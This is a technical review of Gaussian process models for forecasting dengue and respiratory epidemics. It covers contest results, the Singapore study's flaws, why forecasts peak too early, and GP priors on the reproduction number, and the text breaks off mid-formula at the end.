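The organisers ranked the teams by average log score over weeks 0 to 24 of the four test seasons, when a forecast is most useful. The best teams were:

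| Target | San Juan | Iquitos |
|---|---|---|
| Peak week | VectorBiTE | University of California, San Francisco |
| Peak size | Areté | Breaking Bad Bone Fever |
| Season total | Delphi | Breaking Bad Bone Fever |

Johnson and colleagues competed as team VectorBiTE. In their paper, they write that they outperformed all other teams on multiple targets, but Johansson and colleagues credit them with one first place out of six. The two accounts may be based on different weeks, seasons or measures. By the organisers' ranking, the hybrid's clearest success was in forecasting when San Juan's epidemics would peak.

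First place in this contest is also fragile. Each ranking rests on only four outcomes, one per test season, because the seven forecasts from weeks 0 to 24 of a season all concern the same peak. The organisers found that the top team differed between the training and test seasons for every target except the peak week in Iquitos.

### Errors in San Juan

Johnson and colleagues also report mean absolute errors. The organisers' baseline was a SARIMA model with five parameters for San Juan.

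| San Juan | Revised GP | SARIMA baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Peak size, mean absolute error | 25.86 cases | 55.45 cases |
| Peak week, mean absolute error | 4.25 weeks | 6.83 weeks |

The GP's error was 53% smaller for the peak size and 38% smaller for the peak week. An error of 26 cases is about half the width of one of the contest's bins for San Juan, where the highest weekly count in the training data was 461. This is good evidence that matching seasons can predict peaks more accurately than a standard parametric model, though the revision after the contest weakens that evidence.

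These averages don't show how much warning the GP gave. They cover the full season, including forecasts made after the peak, when the right answer is usually already in the data. A model can therefore score well by promptly detecting that the peak has passed. That helps a hospital decide when to send extra staff home, but it doesn't help with hiring them in time.

The SARIMA baseline looks much better by log score. Johansson and colleagues report that it had the best overall calibration of all the models, meaning that its stated probabilities most closely matched how often events happened. They also report that this simple parametric model gave the most skilful forecasts of the peak week, the one target on which VectorBiTE came first among the teams.

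The two findings can both be true, because a model's point forecast can be poor even when its probability distribution is good, and vice versa. Suppose one model assigns a 4% probability to each of 25 weeks, including the actual peak week, and its point forecast is seven weeks off. Its log score is −3.2, slightly better than the null forecast. A second model's point forecast is only four weeks off, but it assigned just 0.1% to the actual peak week, so its log score is −6.9. The first model is worse by absolute error but far better by log score. The comparison is also between different models, since the revised GP did not take part in the contest.

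### Iquitos

The GP's results were weaker in Iquitos. The records there began in 2000, so the model had only five past seasons when it made its first forecast, compared with 15 in San Juan. Those five seasons were split among three severity classes, so at least one class had no more than one season from which to estimate both a typical curve and a noise variance. By the last test season, Iquitos had 12 past seasons and San Juan had 22.

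Iquitos was also harder for the other teams to forecast. After adjusting for the forecast week, the season's features and the number of bins, Johansson and colleagues found that log scores were 0.65 higher in San Juan, meaning that forecasts there gave nearly twice as much probability to the outcome that occurred. More regular seasons in San Juan might have explained the difference, but they found no sign of this, and the timing of peaks varied more there than in Iquitos.

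Two possible reasons for the gap are a short record and a change in the type of dengue virus circulating. Dengue has four virus types, called serotypes, and infection with one gives lasting protection only against that one. Several serotypes had circulated together for decades in San Juan, but in Iquitos, where dengue had arrived more recently, new serotypes replaced old ones during the study. A season after such a replacement may resemble none of the earlier ones, because few people are immune to the new serotype. The contest data can't separate the two explanations.

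The organisers did not score peak size for Iquitos in 2011/2012 because that season had no distinct peak, which leaves three test seasons for that target.

Johnson and colleagues nevertheless argue that, in places with short histories, their approach has an advantage over models with more parameters to estimate, because it does not require knowing how weather drives the disease there. A regression on many weather variables also has to be fitted to five seasons, and more of its estimates can be wrong.

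### Weather regression and curve matching

The GP generally did better than the team's negative binomial regression, even though it used no weather data. The regression predicted each week's cases from earlier cases and the environmental data. It was the natural choice because the contest supplied so much weather data and mosquitoes need warmth and standing water.

One likely reason is the long horizon. A week 0 forecast of a peak in week 22 depends on weather that hasn't happened yet, so the regression first needs a forecast of that weather. The GP needs only the starting level, the calendar and an estimate of severity. Johansson and colleagues suggest another reason, which applies to all entries. Past dengue counts already contain the seasonal pattern that climate produces, so including temperature and rainfall may add parameters but little information.

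Their comparison across teams supports the same conclusion. The table converts their average differences in log score into ratios of the probabilities the forecasts gave to the actual outcome.

| Feature of the entry | Difference in log score | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Combined several models | +1.02 | 2.8 |
| Used climate data | −0.14 | 0.87 |
| Included a mechanistic model | −0.65 | 0.52 |

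Teams chose their own methods, so these differences may partly reflect the teams' skill. The gain from combining models is large, though, and the organisers cite the work of Johnson and colleagues as an example of an ensemble, which combines several models. Some of the success of VectorBiTE's hybrid may therefore come from combining two different models, and we can't tell from the contest how much came from the GP.

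A plain average of all the forecasts, including the baseline, was the only entry to beat the null forecast on every target. Later work has built on this result. *Ensemble approaches for short-term dengue fever forecasts* (2025) tests combined models in more than 180 places, including both contest cities. Public health authorities in Brazil have adopted ensemble forecasts from a later dengue challenge, according to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *New models improve dengue forecasting in Brazil amid unprecedented outbreaks*.

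The alternative most similar to the GP is a curve-matching method from *Superensemble forecasts of dengue outbreaks* (Yamana, Kandula and Shaman, 2016). It describes the current outbreak as a weighted average of past outbreaks and gives the most weight to those that best fit the weeks so far. On San Juan's data, it did better than the GP on two of the three targets. Yamana and colleagues also combined three forecasting systems for San Juan, and the combination was more accurate on average than any one of them.

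Both methods assume that the current season will continue like the past seasons it resembles. Curve matching uses the full curve of each past outbreak, including its timing and shape, while the GP reduces each season to a starting level and a severity, then smooths over seasons that are close on both. Smoothing helps when single seasons are noisy, but it loses detail when shape matters, for instance when a season has two peaks. The result in San Juan suggests that much of the GP's accuracy came from comparing seasons, and that a simpler way of comparing them can do at least as well with 15 or more seasons on record.

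### When no past season fits

The GP forecasts failed in 2009/2010 and 2012/2013, which resembled no past season. Other teams also had trouble. At weeks 12 and 24 of the 2012/2013 season, the teams' forecasts of the peak ranged from among the lowest on record to among the highest. Johansson and colleagues found that a peak ten weeks later than usual reduced the probability that forecasts gave to the actual outcome by about 38%, and a peak one standard deviation higher than usual reduced it by about 35%.

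The formulas show why an unfamiliar season is a particular problem for a GP with these inputs. Suppose a season stays quiet until week 32, then surges to 81 cases in week 36, and the model has to forecast week 40. Past mild seasons had about 4 cases in week 40, and the overall average is 16. Suppose also that the GP has only two observations: one past mild season's count for week 40 and the current season's count for week 36. The length-scale for the week is 4, the noise variance is a tenth of the curve's variance, and the sine wave's effect is small enough to ignore.

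| Similarity of the two seasons | Weight on past season | Weight on current surge | Forecast for week 40 | Standard deviation of the curve, relative to prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 7 cases | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 32 cases | 0.75 |

In the first row, the model classes the season as mild because its early weeks were quiet, and gives it the same starting level as the past season. The kernel then treats the past season's count for week 40 as a direct measurement of week 40 in the current season, and the forecast drops from 81 cases to 7 within four weeks. In the second row, the model treats the season as only partly similar to the past one, so the current surge gets more weight. The forecast is higher than in the first row, and its uncertainty is more than twice as large.

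The model can raise its severity estimate as the surge continues, but this may not improve the forecast. If every severe season on record peaked in the autumn, all of them were declining by week 40, so matching the current season to them instead of to the mild seasons changes the forecast from few cases to a rapid fall. No value between −1 and 1 represents a severe season that peaks late, because the severity code describes only how bad a season is.

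An extra input for timing would let the GP represent a season with a late epidemic, but the model would have to estimate that input from the early weeks, when late and mild epidemics look the same. It would also need past late epidemics to learn from. Until the surge begins, a forecaster can allow for a late epidemic only by assigning some probability to outcomes that are not in the record.

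## Whether flexible kernels capture sharp peaks

Researchers forecast epidemics with GPs partly because they expect a GP to follow sharp peaks. Chakraborty and Chandru (2020) state this expectation most directly in *A robust and non-parametric model for prediction of dengue incidence*, where they write that most dengue models are "not flexible enough to capture the steep and sudden rise and fall" of case counts and propose a GP as the remedy. They argue that parametric models smooth over sudden changes because an equation fixes the shape of their curves. A kernel does not fix the shape, so they conclude that a GP will forecast peaks that the other models miss.

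### From flexible curves to forecast peaks

The first premise holds for some parametric models. A regression on rainfall alone, for example, cannot produce a surge in a month with ordinary rainfall. But others produce very sharp peaks. The simplest SIR model has only two rates to set. If nobody is immune at the start and each infected person at first infects two others, about 15% of the population is infectious at the peak, and the epidemic then collapses.

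The second premise is correct, since the usual kernels give some prior probability to curves of almost any shape, although the hyperparameters make some shapes far more likely than others. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a model that can fit any peak may still be unable to forecast one. For example, a squared exponential kernel with a length-scale of half a week and almost no noise gives a curve that passes through every weekly count, however abrupt the peak. But the correlation between neighbouring weeks is only 0.14, so if the average is 20 cases and the latest count is 80, the forecast for next week is about 24 cases, whether the epidemic is growing or shrinking.

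The word "capture" covers three abilities that need different evidence:

- **Fitting a peak that is already in the data.** This requires only a short enough length-scale or a low enough noise variance.
- **Predicting the turn once a rise has begun.** The model needs to know how long rises last, which it can learn only from earlier seasons or from an input that changes before the cases do.
- **Predicting a peak higher than any on record.** The model has to extrapolate beyond all past counts.

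A GP can forecast a count higher than any in its training data, which gives it an advantage over some competitors in predicting record peaks. For example, the noise-free version of the two-week example forecast 65 cases after a highest count of 54. A random forest cannot do this because it averages the predictions of many decision trees, and each prediction is an average of past counts. An autoregression or an SIR model can also forecast a record count, so this ability does not require a non-parametric model.

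### The Singapore test

Chakraborty and Chandru used Singapore's dengue counts from 2005 to 2016 for training and 2017 for testing. They took log(1 + count), subtracted the average and set the GP's mean function to zero. Each observation had four inputs: the month number, the month's total rainfall, the mean humidity and the mean air temperature. The kernel is a sum of four parts:

| Part | Purpose |
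|---|---|
| Matérn 5/2 | Links neighbouring months |
| Squared exponential times periodic | A yearly cycle that drifts over time |
| Rational quadratic | Small irregularities at several time scales |
| Squared exponential plus independent noise | Measurement error, and weather changes that last more than one month |

The first two parts closely resemble the earlier Brazilian kernel of Albinati and colleagues, which had a separate linear part for weather. The team chose the Singapore kernel's 12 hyperparameters by maximising the marginal likelihood.

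The comparison included ARIMA (the non-seasonal form of SARIMA), a random forest and a generalised additive model, which adds up a smooth curve for each input. The table gives the errors on the log scale, and its column of factors converts each test RMSE into a ratio between forecast and outcome, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Training RMSE | Test RMSE | Test error as a factor | Test MAD |
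|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP | 0.00000083 | 0.260 | 1.30 | 0.262 |
| ARIMA | 0.521 | 0.562 | 1.75 | 0.512 |
| Additive model | 0.608 | 0.682 | 1.98 | 0.883 |
| Random forest | 0.676 | 0.719 | 2.05 | 1.101 |

The GP's test error was less than half of ARIMA's, with a typical GP forecast missing by about 30% and a typical ARIMA forecast by about 75%. But the results do not support the idea that the GP did better because it is more flexible. The non-parametric random forest and the additive model are also much more flexible than ARIMA, and they should have beaten it if rigid equations were the main problem, but both did worse.

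The training error also needs explaining. An RMSE of 0.00000083 means that the GP reproduced past counts to within about a ten-thousandth of one percent. By the GP formulas, the gaps between the observations and the fitted curve are the entries of

$$\sigma^2(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y$$

so gaps this small normally mean that the noise variance is almost zero. The model would then treat every reported count as exact and every random jump as a real change in dengue. There is another possibility. The fourth part of the kernel contains the noise, and if the software uses the whole kernel to compare an observation with itself, the prediction at that point equals the observation whatever the noise variance. In either case, the training error says nothing about whether the model can forecast a peak.

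The same number implies that the test was probably smaller than it looks. Singapore publishes weekly counts, but the inputs are monthly. Weeks in the same month would have identical inputs, and a GP makes the same prediction for identical inputs, so it could not have matched their different counts almost perfectly. The team must therefore have combined the weeks into months or used inputs that the paper does not describe. If the data were monthly, the training set had 144 observations and the test set had 12. Monthly totals also flatten short peaks before any model is fitted.

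One test year contains at most one epidemic, and 2017 was a poor year for testing peaks. Singapore had roughly 2,800 dengue cases that year, down from about 13,000 in 2016. Good results in 2017 show that a model can forecast a quiet year, but not that it can anticipate a steep rise or a record peak. Chakraborty and Chandru also do not report errors for the size or timing of the peak, or the coverage of the forecast intervals.

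Several details that affect the difficulty of the test are missing:

- **The weather.** To predict August 2017, the model needs the rainfall, humidity and temperature of August 2017. Chakraborty and Chandru do not explain where these values came from. If they used the recorded weather, the GP had information that no forecaster would have had in advance.
- **The horizon.** The forecasts may have been for one month ahead with regular updates, or for all of 2017 from the end of 2016. The second task is far harder, and the comparison is fair only if every model had the same task.
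- **The competitors' inputs.** ARIMA normally uses only past counts. If the GP also had the weather, part of its lead may come from the extra data.

Chakraborty and Chandru write that cross-validation dealt with overfitting. They divided the data into ten parts but do not say how. If they assigned months at random, the training data usually included the months before and after the one being predicted, which makes prediction much easier. With the kernel and noise of the two-week example, the curve's standard deviation in a given week is 0.30 when the data include the weeks on either side, and 0.52 when they include the two preceding weeks instead. Random folds therefore test whether a model can fill gaps, and they can favour a short length-scale that is useless for predicting beyond the end of the series.

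The MAD column has an error or an unusual definition. The paper calls it the mean absolute deviation, but it is larger than the RMSE, which is impossible, for the GP, the additive model and the random forest in both training and testing. The MAE in the Ghanaian malaria study has the same problem. The team used R and may have calculated the column with its "mad" function, which returns the median absolute deviation multiplied by 1.48. That quantity can exceed the RMSE. It also ignores any constant bias, so a model that was always 40% too low could still get a good score.

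### Why a rising forecast turns down too early

Because of its forecast formula, a zero-mean GP with a stationary kernel tends to predict that a rise in cases will end sooner than it does. A kernel is stationary if the covariance between two weeks depends only on the gap between them.

Consider a squared exponential kernel with length-scale ℓ. Suppose the model knows only two things about the log curve: its height *a* above the average and its slope *b*, the current growth per week. The covariance between the curve *h* weeks ahead and its present height is *v* exp(−*h*²/2ℓ²). The covariance with its present slope is the same quantity multiplied by *h*/ℓ². The slope has variance *v*/ℓ² and is uncorrelated with the height at the same moment. Putting these into the forecast formula gives

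$$\mu(h)=(a+bh)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{h^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The first factor is a straight line, which continues the current growth. The second shrinks the line towards zero, slowly at first and then quickly. Setting the derivative to zero gives the time until the forecast turns down:

$$h^{*}=\sqrt{\ell^2+\left(\frac{a}{2b}\right)^2}-\frac{a}{2b}$$

For an epidemic that is above average and growing, *h*\* is always shorter than the length-scale, and it gets shorter as the epidemic gets larger. The next table shows this for an epidemic that doubles every two weeks, with an average of 20 cases and a length-scale of 4 weeks.

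| Weeks since cases passed the average | Latest count | Forecast weeks until the turn | Forecast peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4.0 | 46 |
| 2 | 40 | 3.1 | 74 |
| 4 | 80 | 2.5 | 128 |
| 6 | 160 | 2.0 | 231 |

At week 0 the model forecasts a peak of 46 cases in week 4, but the count that week is 80 and still rising. By then the forecast peak has moved to between weeks 6 and 7, and two weeks later it moves to week 8. Each forecast puts the peak too early, and the model assigns a higher probability to a peak being close as the epidemic becomes more serious.

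The forecast interval may also miss continued growth. With a prior variance of 1, the 95% interval for the curve four weeks after the count of 80 runs from about 39 to 294 cases, but cases would reach 320 if they kept doubling every two weeks.

A longer record gives the model more than the height and slope of the log curve. If the curve has been rising in a straight line, the record also shows that growth has not slowed. In the third row of the table, this delays the forecast's turn from 2.5 weeks to 3.4 but does not prevent it.

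Noise makes the forecast turn down sooner, mainly because it makes the slope harder to estimate. With a noise variance of 0.1, the difference between two weekly log counts has a noise standard deviation of 0.45. An epidemic that doubles every two weeks raises the log count by only 0.35 a week, so a single weekly rise is weak evidence of growth, and the GP reduces its slope estimate accordingly. If it halves the slope in the third row, the forecast turns down after 1.7 weeks instead of 2.5.

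Incomplete reports have a similar effect. If the last count is only 75% complete, the model receives 60 cases instead of 80. The apparent growth over the latest week falls from 0.35 to 0.06, and a model that estimated the slope from that week alone would predict the turn in 0.8 weeks.

Forecasts from rougher kernels turn down even sooner. For the same count of 80 and growth, a Matérn 5/2 kernel with a length-scale of 4 weeks predicts a peak of 105 cases in 1.5 weeks. Chakraborty and Chandru use this kernel to link neighbouring observations, as do Albinati and colleagues.

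### What postpones the turn

The simplest change is a longer length-scale. In the example with 80 cases, a length-scale of 2 weeks gives a forecast that peaks at 93 cases after 0.8 weeks, while a length-scale of 8 weeks gives one that peaks at 274 cases after 6.2 weeks. But an 8-week length-scale makes it hard to fit a peak that rises and falls within a month. So with a single stationary kernel, the settings that fit sharp peaks best are poor at predicting how far a rise will go. Adding a second kernel with a longer length-scale helps if past seasons show how the slower part behaves.

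Another option is to put a trend in the mean function, so that the forecast returns to the trend instead of the average. But a forecast that follows a rising straight line on the log scale never peaks, whereas one that returns to the average peaks too early. For example, cases that double every two weeks go from 80 to 5,120 in twelve weeks and keep rising. A seasonal average in the mean function eventually turns down, but only at the usual time of year.

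A GP that models the growth rate instead of the case count gives less extreme forecasts. Far ahead, the predicted growth rate returns to zero, so predicted case counts level off without falling.

Non-stationary kernels let the assumptions differ between times of year. One way to build them is input warping, which replaces the date *t* with a new time scale *u*(*t*) and applies an ordinary kernel to that:

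$$k(t,t')=v\exp\!\left(-\frac{(u(t)-u(t'))^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Suppose *u* advances by 2 units a week in the dengue season and by half a unit a week outside it. If ℓ is 4 units, the effective length-scale is 2 weeks during the season and 8 weeks during the rest of the year. The model can then follow a steep epidemic without fitting every isolated case in the quiet months. The sine wave input of Johnson and colleagues has a similar effect.

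Warping improves the fit more than the forecast. The short length-scale in the dengue season shortens the time until a rising forecast turns down, from 2.5 weeks to 0.8 in the example. Its main benefit for forecasts is wider intervals during the season, when the curve can change quickly. The analyst also has to choose or estimate *u*, and the kernel gives rapid changes a low probability in the usual quiet months, even if an epidemic arrives then.

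Chakraborty and Chandru give warping as another reason for taking logarithms of the counts, but warping changes the inputs, and the logarithm changes the outputs. The parts of their kernel that depend on the date are still stationary after the transformation, so the model treats log counts as equally quick to change in every month. They also point out that Singapore's counts vary more in some months than in others, yet their kernel has one noise variance for the whole year.

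Information about how past epidemics ended may be the most useful addition. Johnson and colleagues' severity input provides this, so the forecast can keep rising for months if cases usually did in past severe seasons. This approach failed in the two San Juan seasons that were unlike any previous season on record.

### Why the average forecast looks flat

A mean forecast can be flat even when the model gives a sharp peak high probability. Suppose two epidemics are equally likely. One peaks at 100 cases in week 10 and falls to 20 by week 14. The other has 20 cases in week 10 and peaks at 100 in week 14. The mean forecast is 60 cases in both weeks, even though a peak of 100 is certain.

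The flat forecast scores better on squared error. Whichever epidemic occurs, the forecast of 60 misses by 40 cases in each of the two weeks, for an RMSE of 40. A forecaster who always predicts the first epidemic is exactly right half the time and misses by 80 in both weeks the other half, for an RMSE of 57 over many seasons. A model can therefore have a low RMSE without ever forecasting a peak of the right height. This limits what can be concluded from the Singapore result, because RMSE was one of only two measures in that study.

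Sampled trajectories, which Johnson and colleagues used for dengue, avoid the problem. They all peak at 100, half in week 10 and half in week 14, so a hospital learns it will need beds for 100 patients but not when.

A GP keeps only part of this information, because its joint distribution is normal. For simplicity, this example applies the GP to the counts themselves. The two possible epidemics give each week a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 40, and the two weeks have a correlation of −1. In a joint normal distribution with these values, the higher of the two weeks averages 92 cases, which is close to the true peak of 100. But about 38% of the trajectories stay between 40 and 80 cases in both weeks, including the most likely one, 60 and 60, and neither epidemic does that.

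To represent two separate possibilities, the forecaster has to combine several GPs, such as one for early epidemics and one for late ones, and draw each trajectory from one of them. Weighting the GPs by how well they fit the season so far would then move the forecast towards one peak as new case counts come in.

### Early and flat forecasts in Germany and the United States

Recent multi-model evaluations show the same errors outside the GP literature. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) describes a real-time forecasting platform. Eight models forecast visits to family doctors for acute respiratory infections and hospital admissions for severe acute respiratory infections (SARI). Confirmed influenza and respiratory syncytial virus had one model each.

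Most of the models did better than simple benchmarks, and the forecasts were well calibrated overall, but they were weakest around the peak. Many models predicted curves that were too flat and turned down too early. For SARI, they predicted the downturn in late January, but it came in mid-February. Averaging over possible peak weeks can explain the flatness, but it explains less fully why the predicted downturn was two or three weeks early. One season is not enough to tell whether the models are usually early or this peak was unusually late.

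The study's abstract does not name the eight models, so it gives no evidence that any of them was a GP. The platform's forerunner did not include a GP. In *Integrating nowcasts into an ensemble of data-driven forecasting models for SARI hospitalizations*, Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle (2026) tested three models on the 2023/24 season: a seasonal regression with negative binomial counts, a set of decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of those before it, and a neural network. They also tested an ensemble that averaged the three models' forecasts.

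In the first weeks of 2024, the ensemble forecast implied that the peak had passed, but a second, higher peak followed. No earlier year in the data had two peaks so close together, so the models had no example to learn from. The 95% intervals still contained most outcomes, but around the peak they were so wide that they were of little use.

Reporting delays were probably not the main cause. The first release of a week's data contained only about 75% of admissions, but the forecasts started from corrected counts. Wolffram and colleagues found that this correction removed almost all the loss in accuracy from the delays. When they gave the models the final counts instead, the forecasts improved little, and some became slightly worse.

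Comparing the individual models tests flexibility more directly. The decision trees and the neural network, both highly flexible, tended to forecast too few admissions, largely because they missed the second peak. After that peak, they predicted the steep fall more accurately than the regression did. Among people aged 15 to 34, however, admissions stayed high into the summer, and the two flexible models kept forecasting a return to the usual level, while the regression adapted better. Flexible models can learn the shape of past seasons so well that they have trouble forecasting a season with a different shape.

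Wolffram and colleagues also saw an effect like the GP's pull towards its average in a regression that predicted each week's count as a fixed seasonal level plus a share of recent counts. For the separate age groups, forecasts with the fixed level adapted poorly when a season was larger or smaller than earlier ones. When the team removed the fixed level, the forecasts followed recent counts more closely. This is similar to replacing a GP's fixed mean with one that depends on the latest data.

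Their results also illustrate why correlation and ranking, the main tests of the Brazilian dengue GP, are weak tests for peaks. They scored how well the forecasts ranked the weeks from fewest admissions to most, with 1 as a perfect score. At a horizon of four weeks, the ensemble scored 0.951, while a baseline that only repeated the pattern of earlier years scored 0.966. The weeks were easy to rank because the season is regular, even though the size of the peak was hard to predict.

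US influenza forecasts had the same difficulty a year later. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) covers 39 models from a season in which weekly hospital admissions peaked above 40,000 in the last week of December. The ensemble ranked seventh and was one of 12 models that beat the baseline in every jurisdiction, but its 50% and 95% intervals did not capture either the rise in late December or the fall in mid-January. CDC groups the models into statistical, mechanistic, machine learning and ensemble types, so the evaluation does not show how many were GPs.

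We cannot tell from these evaluations whether a GP would have done better. But rigid equations are an unlikely explanation for the missed peaks, because models that differed widely in flexibility made similar errors. A more likely explanation is that recent counts contain little information about when a rise will end. In a simple epidemic, a rise ends when too few susceptible people remain to sustain growth, and a case series does not record how many people are susceptible. Wolffram and colleagues suggest that because mechanistic models track susceptible people, they may predict such turning points better, even in an unusual season.

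## Gaussian processes placed on transmission instead of case counts

In most of the models so far, the GP describes the epidemic curve, so the forecast returns to the curve's average level. A GP can instead describe how fast the disease is spreading. An equation for transmission then turns that rate into infections, and a model of delays and reporting turns the infections into case counts.

### The renewal equation

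The usual equation for transmission is the renewal equation:

$$I_t = R_t\sum_{s\ge 1} g_s\,I_{t-s}$$

Here *I*<sub>t</sub> is the number of new infections on day *t*, and *g*<sub>s</sub> is the share of onward infections that happen *s* days after a person catches the disease. These shares add up to 1 and form the generation interval distribution. The sum is therefore a weighted count of recently infected people, and *R*<sub>t</sub> is the reproduction number. Because *R*<sub>t</sub> cannot be negative, the GP describes its logarithm:

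$$\log R_t\sim\mathcal{GP}(0,k)$$

The mean of zero corresponds to *R*<sub>t</sub> = 1, where infections neither grow nor shrink in the long run.

Suppose half of onward infections happen after one week and half after two, and every infection immediately becomes a reported case. The last two weeks had 60 and 80 cases. If *R*<sub>t</sub> is 1.5, next week will have 1.5 × (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60) = 105 cases, and the week after will have 139. Cases soon grow by 32% a week, and the equation does not limit them to the range of past counts.

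The table compares this forecast with two GP forecasts, both using a squared exponential kernel with a length-scale of 4 weeks. The GP on log *R*<sub>t</sub> starts from the current value of 1.5. The GP on log counts starts from the current count and growth, and its average is 20 cases.

| Weeks ahead | *R*<sub>t</sub> stays at 1.5 | GP on log *R*<sub>t</sub> | GP on log counts |
|---|---|---|---|
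| 1 | 105 | 104 | 101 |
| 2 | 139 | 131 | 113 |
| 4 | 241 | 186 | 93 |
| 8 | 729 | 244 | 33 |
| 12 | 2,206 | 252 | 21 |

Both GPs return to their mean, which ends the epidemic in the forecast from the GP on log counts. The GP on log *R*<sub>t</sub> has a mean of zero, so in its forecast cases stop growing but stay at about 250 a week, three times the highest count so far.

This plateau is also unrealistic, since epidemics decline once enough people become immune or change their behaviour. The mean forecast of log *R*<sub>t</sub> usually drops below zero only if *R*<sub>t</sub> was already falling when the data ended. If log *R*<sub>t</sub> is 0.3 and falling by 0.1 a week, this kernel predicts that it will reach zero in three weeks and that infections will peak at about that time.

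Errors in *R*<sub>t</sub> also compound, because they affect every generation of infections. If log *R*<sub>t</sub> is too high by 0.05 for ten generations, the forecast is too high by a factor of 1.65.

### New Zealand's forecasts for the 2025 winter

*Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Plank, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that used a GP on log *R*<sub>t</sub> as a season unfolded. From June to October 2025, an Australian and New Zealand research consortium sent health officials 15 weekly reports on SARS-CoV-2, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The SARS-CoV-2 data were national counts of confirmed cases and hospital admissions. For influenza and RSV, the team had only data on admissions to four Auckland hospitals, in a region of about 1.2 million people.

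For each day, the forecasting model draws log *R*<sub>t</sub> from the GP, given its earlier values. The renewal equation then gives the expected number of new infections, and a Poisson distribution gives the actual number. Delay distributions spread these infections over the later days when they lead to a report or an admission. A negative binomial distribution describes the scatter in the daily counts, after an adjustment for the day of the week.

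The team fitted the model with a particle filter, which simulates 100,000 possible epidemics one day at a time. After each day, the filter resamples the epidemics in proportion to how well they match that day's counts, so those that fit poorly drop out. It then simulates the remaining epidemics for another 28 days to produce the forecast.

The kernel is a Matérn 5/2 with a length-scale of 30 days and a standard deviation of 0.1 for log *R*<sub>t</sub>. The team chose both values by eye because estimating them would have made the weekly calculation too slow. The values are restrictive, since before any data arrive the model gives a 95% probability that *R*<sub>t</sub> lies between 0.82 and 1.22 on a given day.

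The effect of this range on case counts depends on the generation interval. For influenza, the assumed mean is 2.6 days, so infections double in about nine days when *R*<sub>t</sub> is 1.22. For RSV, with a mean of 7.5 days, doubling takes about 26 days at the same *R*<sub>t</sub>. Plank and colleagues observed that RSV forecasts reacted less to short-term fluctuations, which they attribute partly to the longer generation interval.

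They scored forecasts from 20 weekly start dates with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome. Lower scores are better. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so a forecast that misses by a factor of 1.28 scores 0.25 on the log scale used here.

| Forecast | Mean CRPS | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
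|---|---|---|---|
| SARS-CoV-2 cases | 0.25 | 60.9% | 99.5% |
| SARS-CoV-2 admissions | 0.39 | 61.1% | 97.7% |
| Influenza admissions | 0.45 | 62.7% | 99.6% |
| RSV admissions | 0.32 | 68.5% | 98.2% |

All the intervals were too wide, and the 95% intervals for daily RSV admissions almost always included zero. The forecasts also lagged the rise in SARS-CoV-2 at the start of the season and were too low at first, although most outcomes still fell inside the intervals. Near the influenza peak, the forecast from 29 June was somewhat too high and very uncertain, but the next week's was better. Plank and colleagues explain that the model continues the current trend and gradually returns to the prior, so it cannot predict a change before it appears in the data.

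Late reports probably made the forecasts too low as well. Health agencies regularly raised the latest week's SARS-CoV-2 case counts a week later, and the model did not correct for this because the team had no record of revisions from earlier seasons.

The evaluation includes no competing model, not even a baseline that carries the latest count forward. It therefore shows that the intervals were wide enough, but not whether modelling *R*<sub>t</sub> improved the forecasts. It also starts in May, although the reports did not include forecasts until August, so officials never received the early ones.

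### EpiNow2 and GPs on the growth rate

EpiNow2 is a widely used package that estimates *R*<sub>t</sub> from case counts using a renewal equation, accounting for reporting delays and negative binomial noise. Sebastian and Minin (2025), in *Gaussian Process Priors with Markov Properties for Effective Reproduction Number Inference*, describe its default prior as a GP with a Matérn 3/2 kernel on the changes in log *R*<sub>t</sub> from one time step to the next. To save computation, the package approximates the GP by a weighted sum of a limited number of fixed smooth functions.

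With a GP prior on changes in *R*<sub>t</sub>, the predicted changes return to zero far ahead, so *R*<sub>t</sub> settles at whatever level it has reached and cases continue to grow or shrink exponentially. In the weekly example, this prior gives a forecast like the one with *R*<sub>t</sub> fixed at 1.5, not the one that levels off at about 250 cases.

Sam Abbott and Sebastian Funk, two of the package's authors, put a GP on the growth rate instead in a model for COVID-19 swab surveys. Steyn, Chadeau-Hyam and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian model for repeated cross-sectional epidemic prevalence survey data*, explain how it works. The daily growth rate *r*<sub>t</sub> follows a zero-mean GP with a squared exponential kernel, and infections accumulate that growth:

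$$\log I_t\approx\log I_0+\sum_{s=1}^{t} r_s$$

The sum is approximate because the model uses the log odds of infection, which are close to the log probability when infections are rare. Projecting infections this way requires no generation interval. The renewal equation is needed only afterwards, to convert the infection curve into *R*<sub>t</sub>. Projected infections eventually level off, as they do with a GP on log *R*<sub>t</sub>.

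Steyn and colleagues compared this model with two other smoothing methods on simulated data and on 2.5 million swabs from England. All three gave similar estimates of how many people were infected, but their estimates of the growth rate and *R*<sub>t</sub> depended more on the smoothing assumptions. In the simulations, the GP gave narrower intervals for growth than a random walk. These intervals were accurate when growth changed smoothly, but missed the true value too often when growth was more variable. This is a problem for forecasting because future counts depend directly on the growth rate.

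She, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Epidemic Spread*, applied a GP to growth in case counts without modelling infections. They measured growth as the difference between the log case count on one day and the log count seven days earlier, using COVID-19 data from the United Kingdom. The GP used each 30 days of data to predict the next 20, and 94.29% of outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals.

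However, the team had first replaced each day's cases with a 30-day rolling average, so even for a forecast 20 days ahead, 10 of the 30 days in the average were already known. With six other smoothing windows, from 1 to 50 days, coverage was only 73% to 86%.

She and colleagues also prove an error bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the true growth Δ and the predicted mean μ satisfies

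$$|\Delta(t)-\mu(t)|\le\sqrt{\gamma}\,s(t)+\xi,\qquad \gamma=2\log\!\left(\frac{T}{2\tau\delta}+\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

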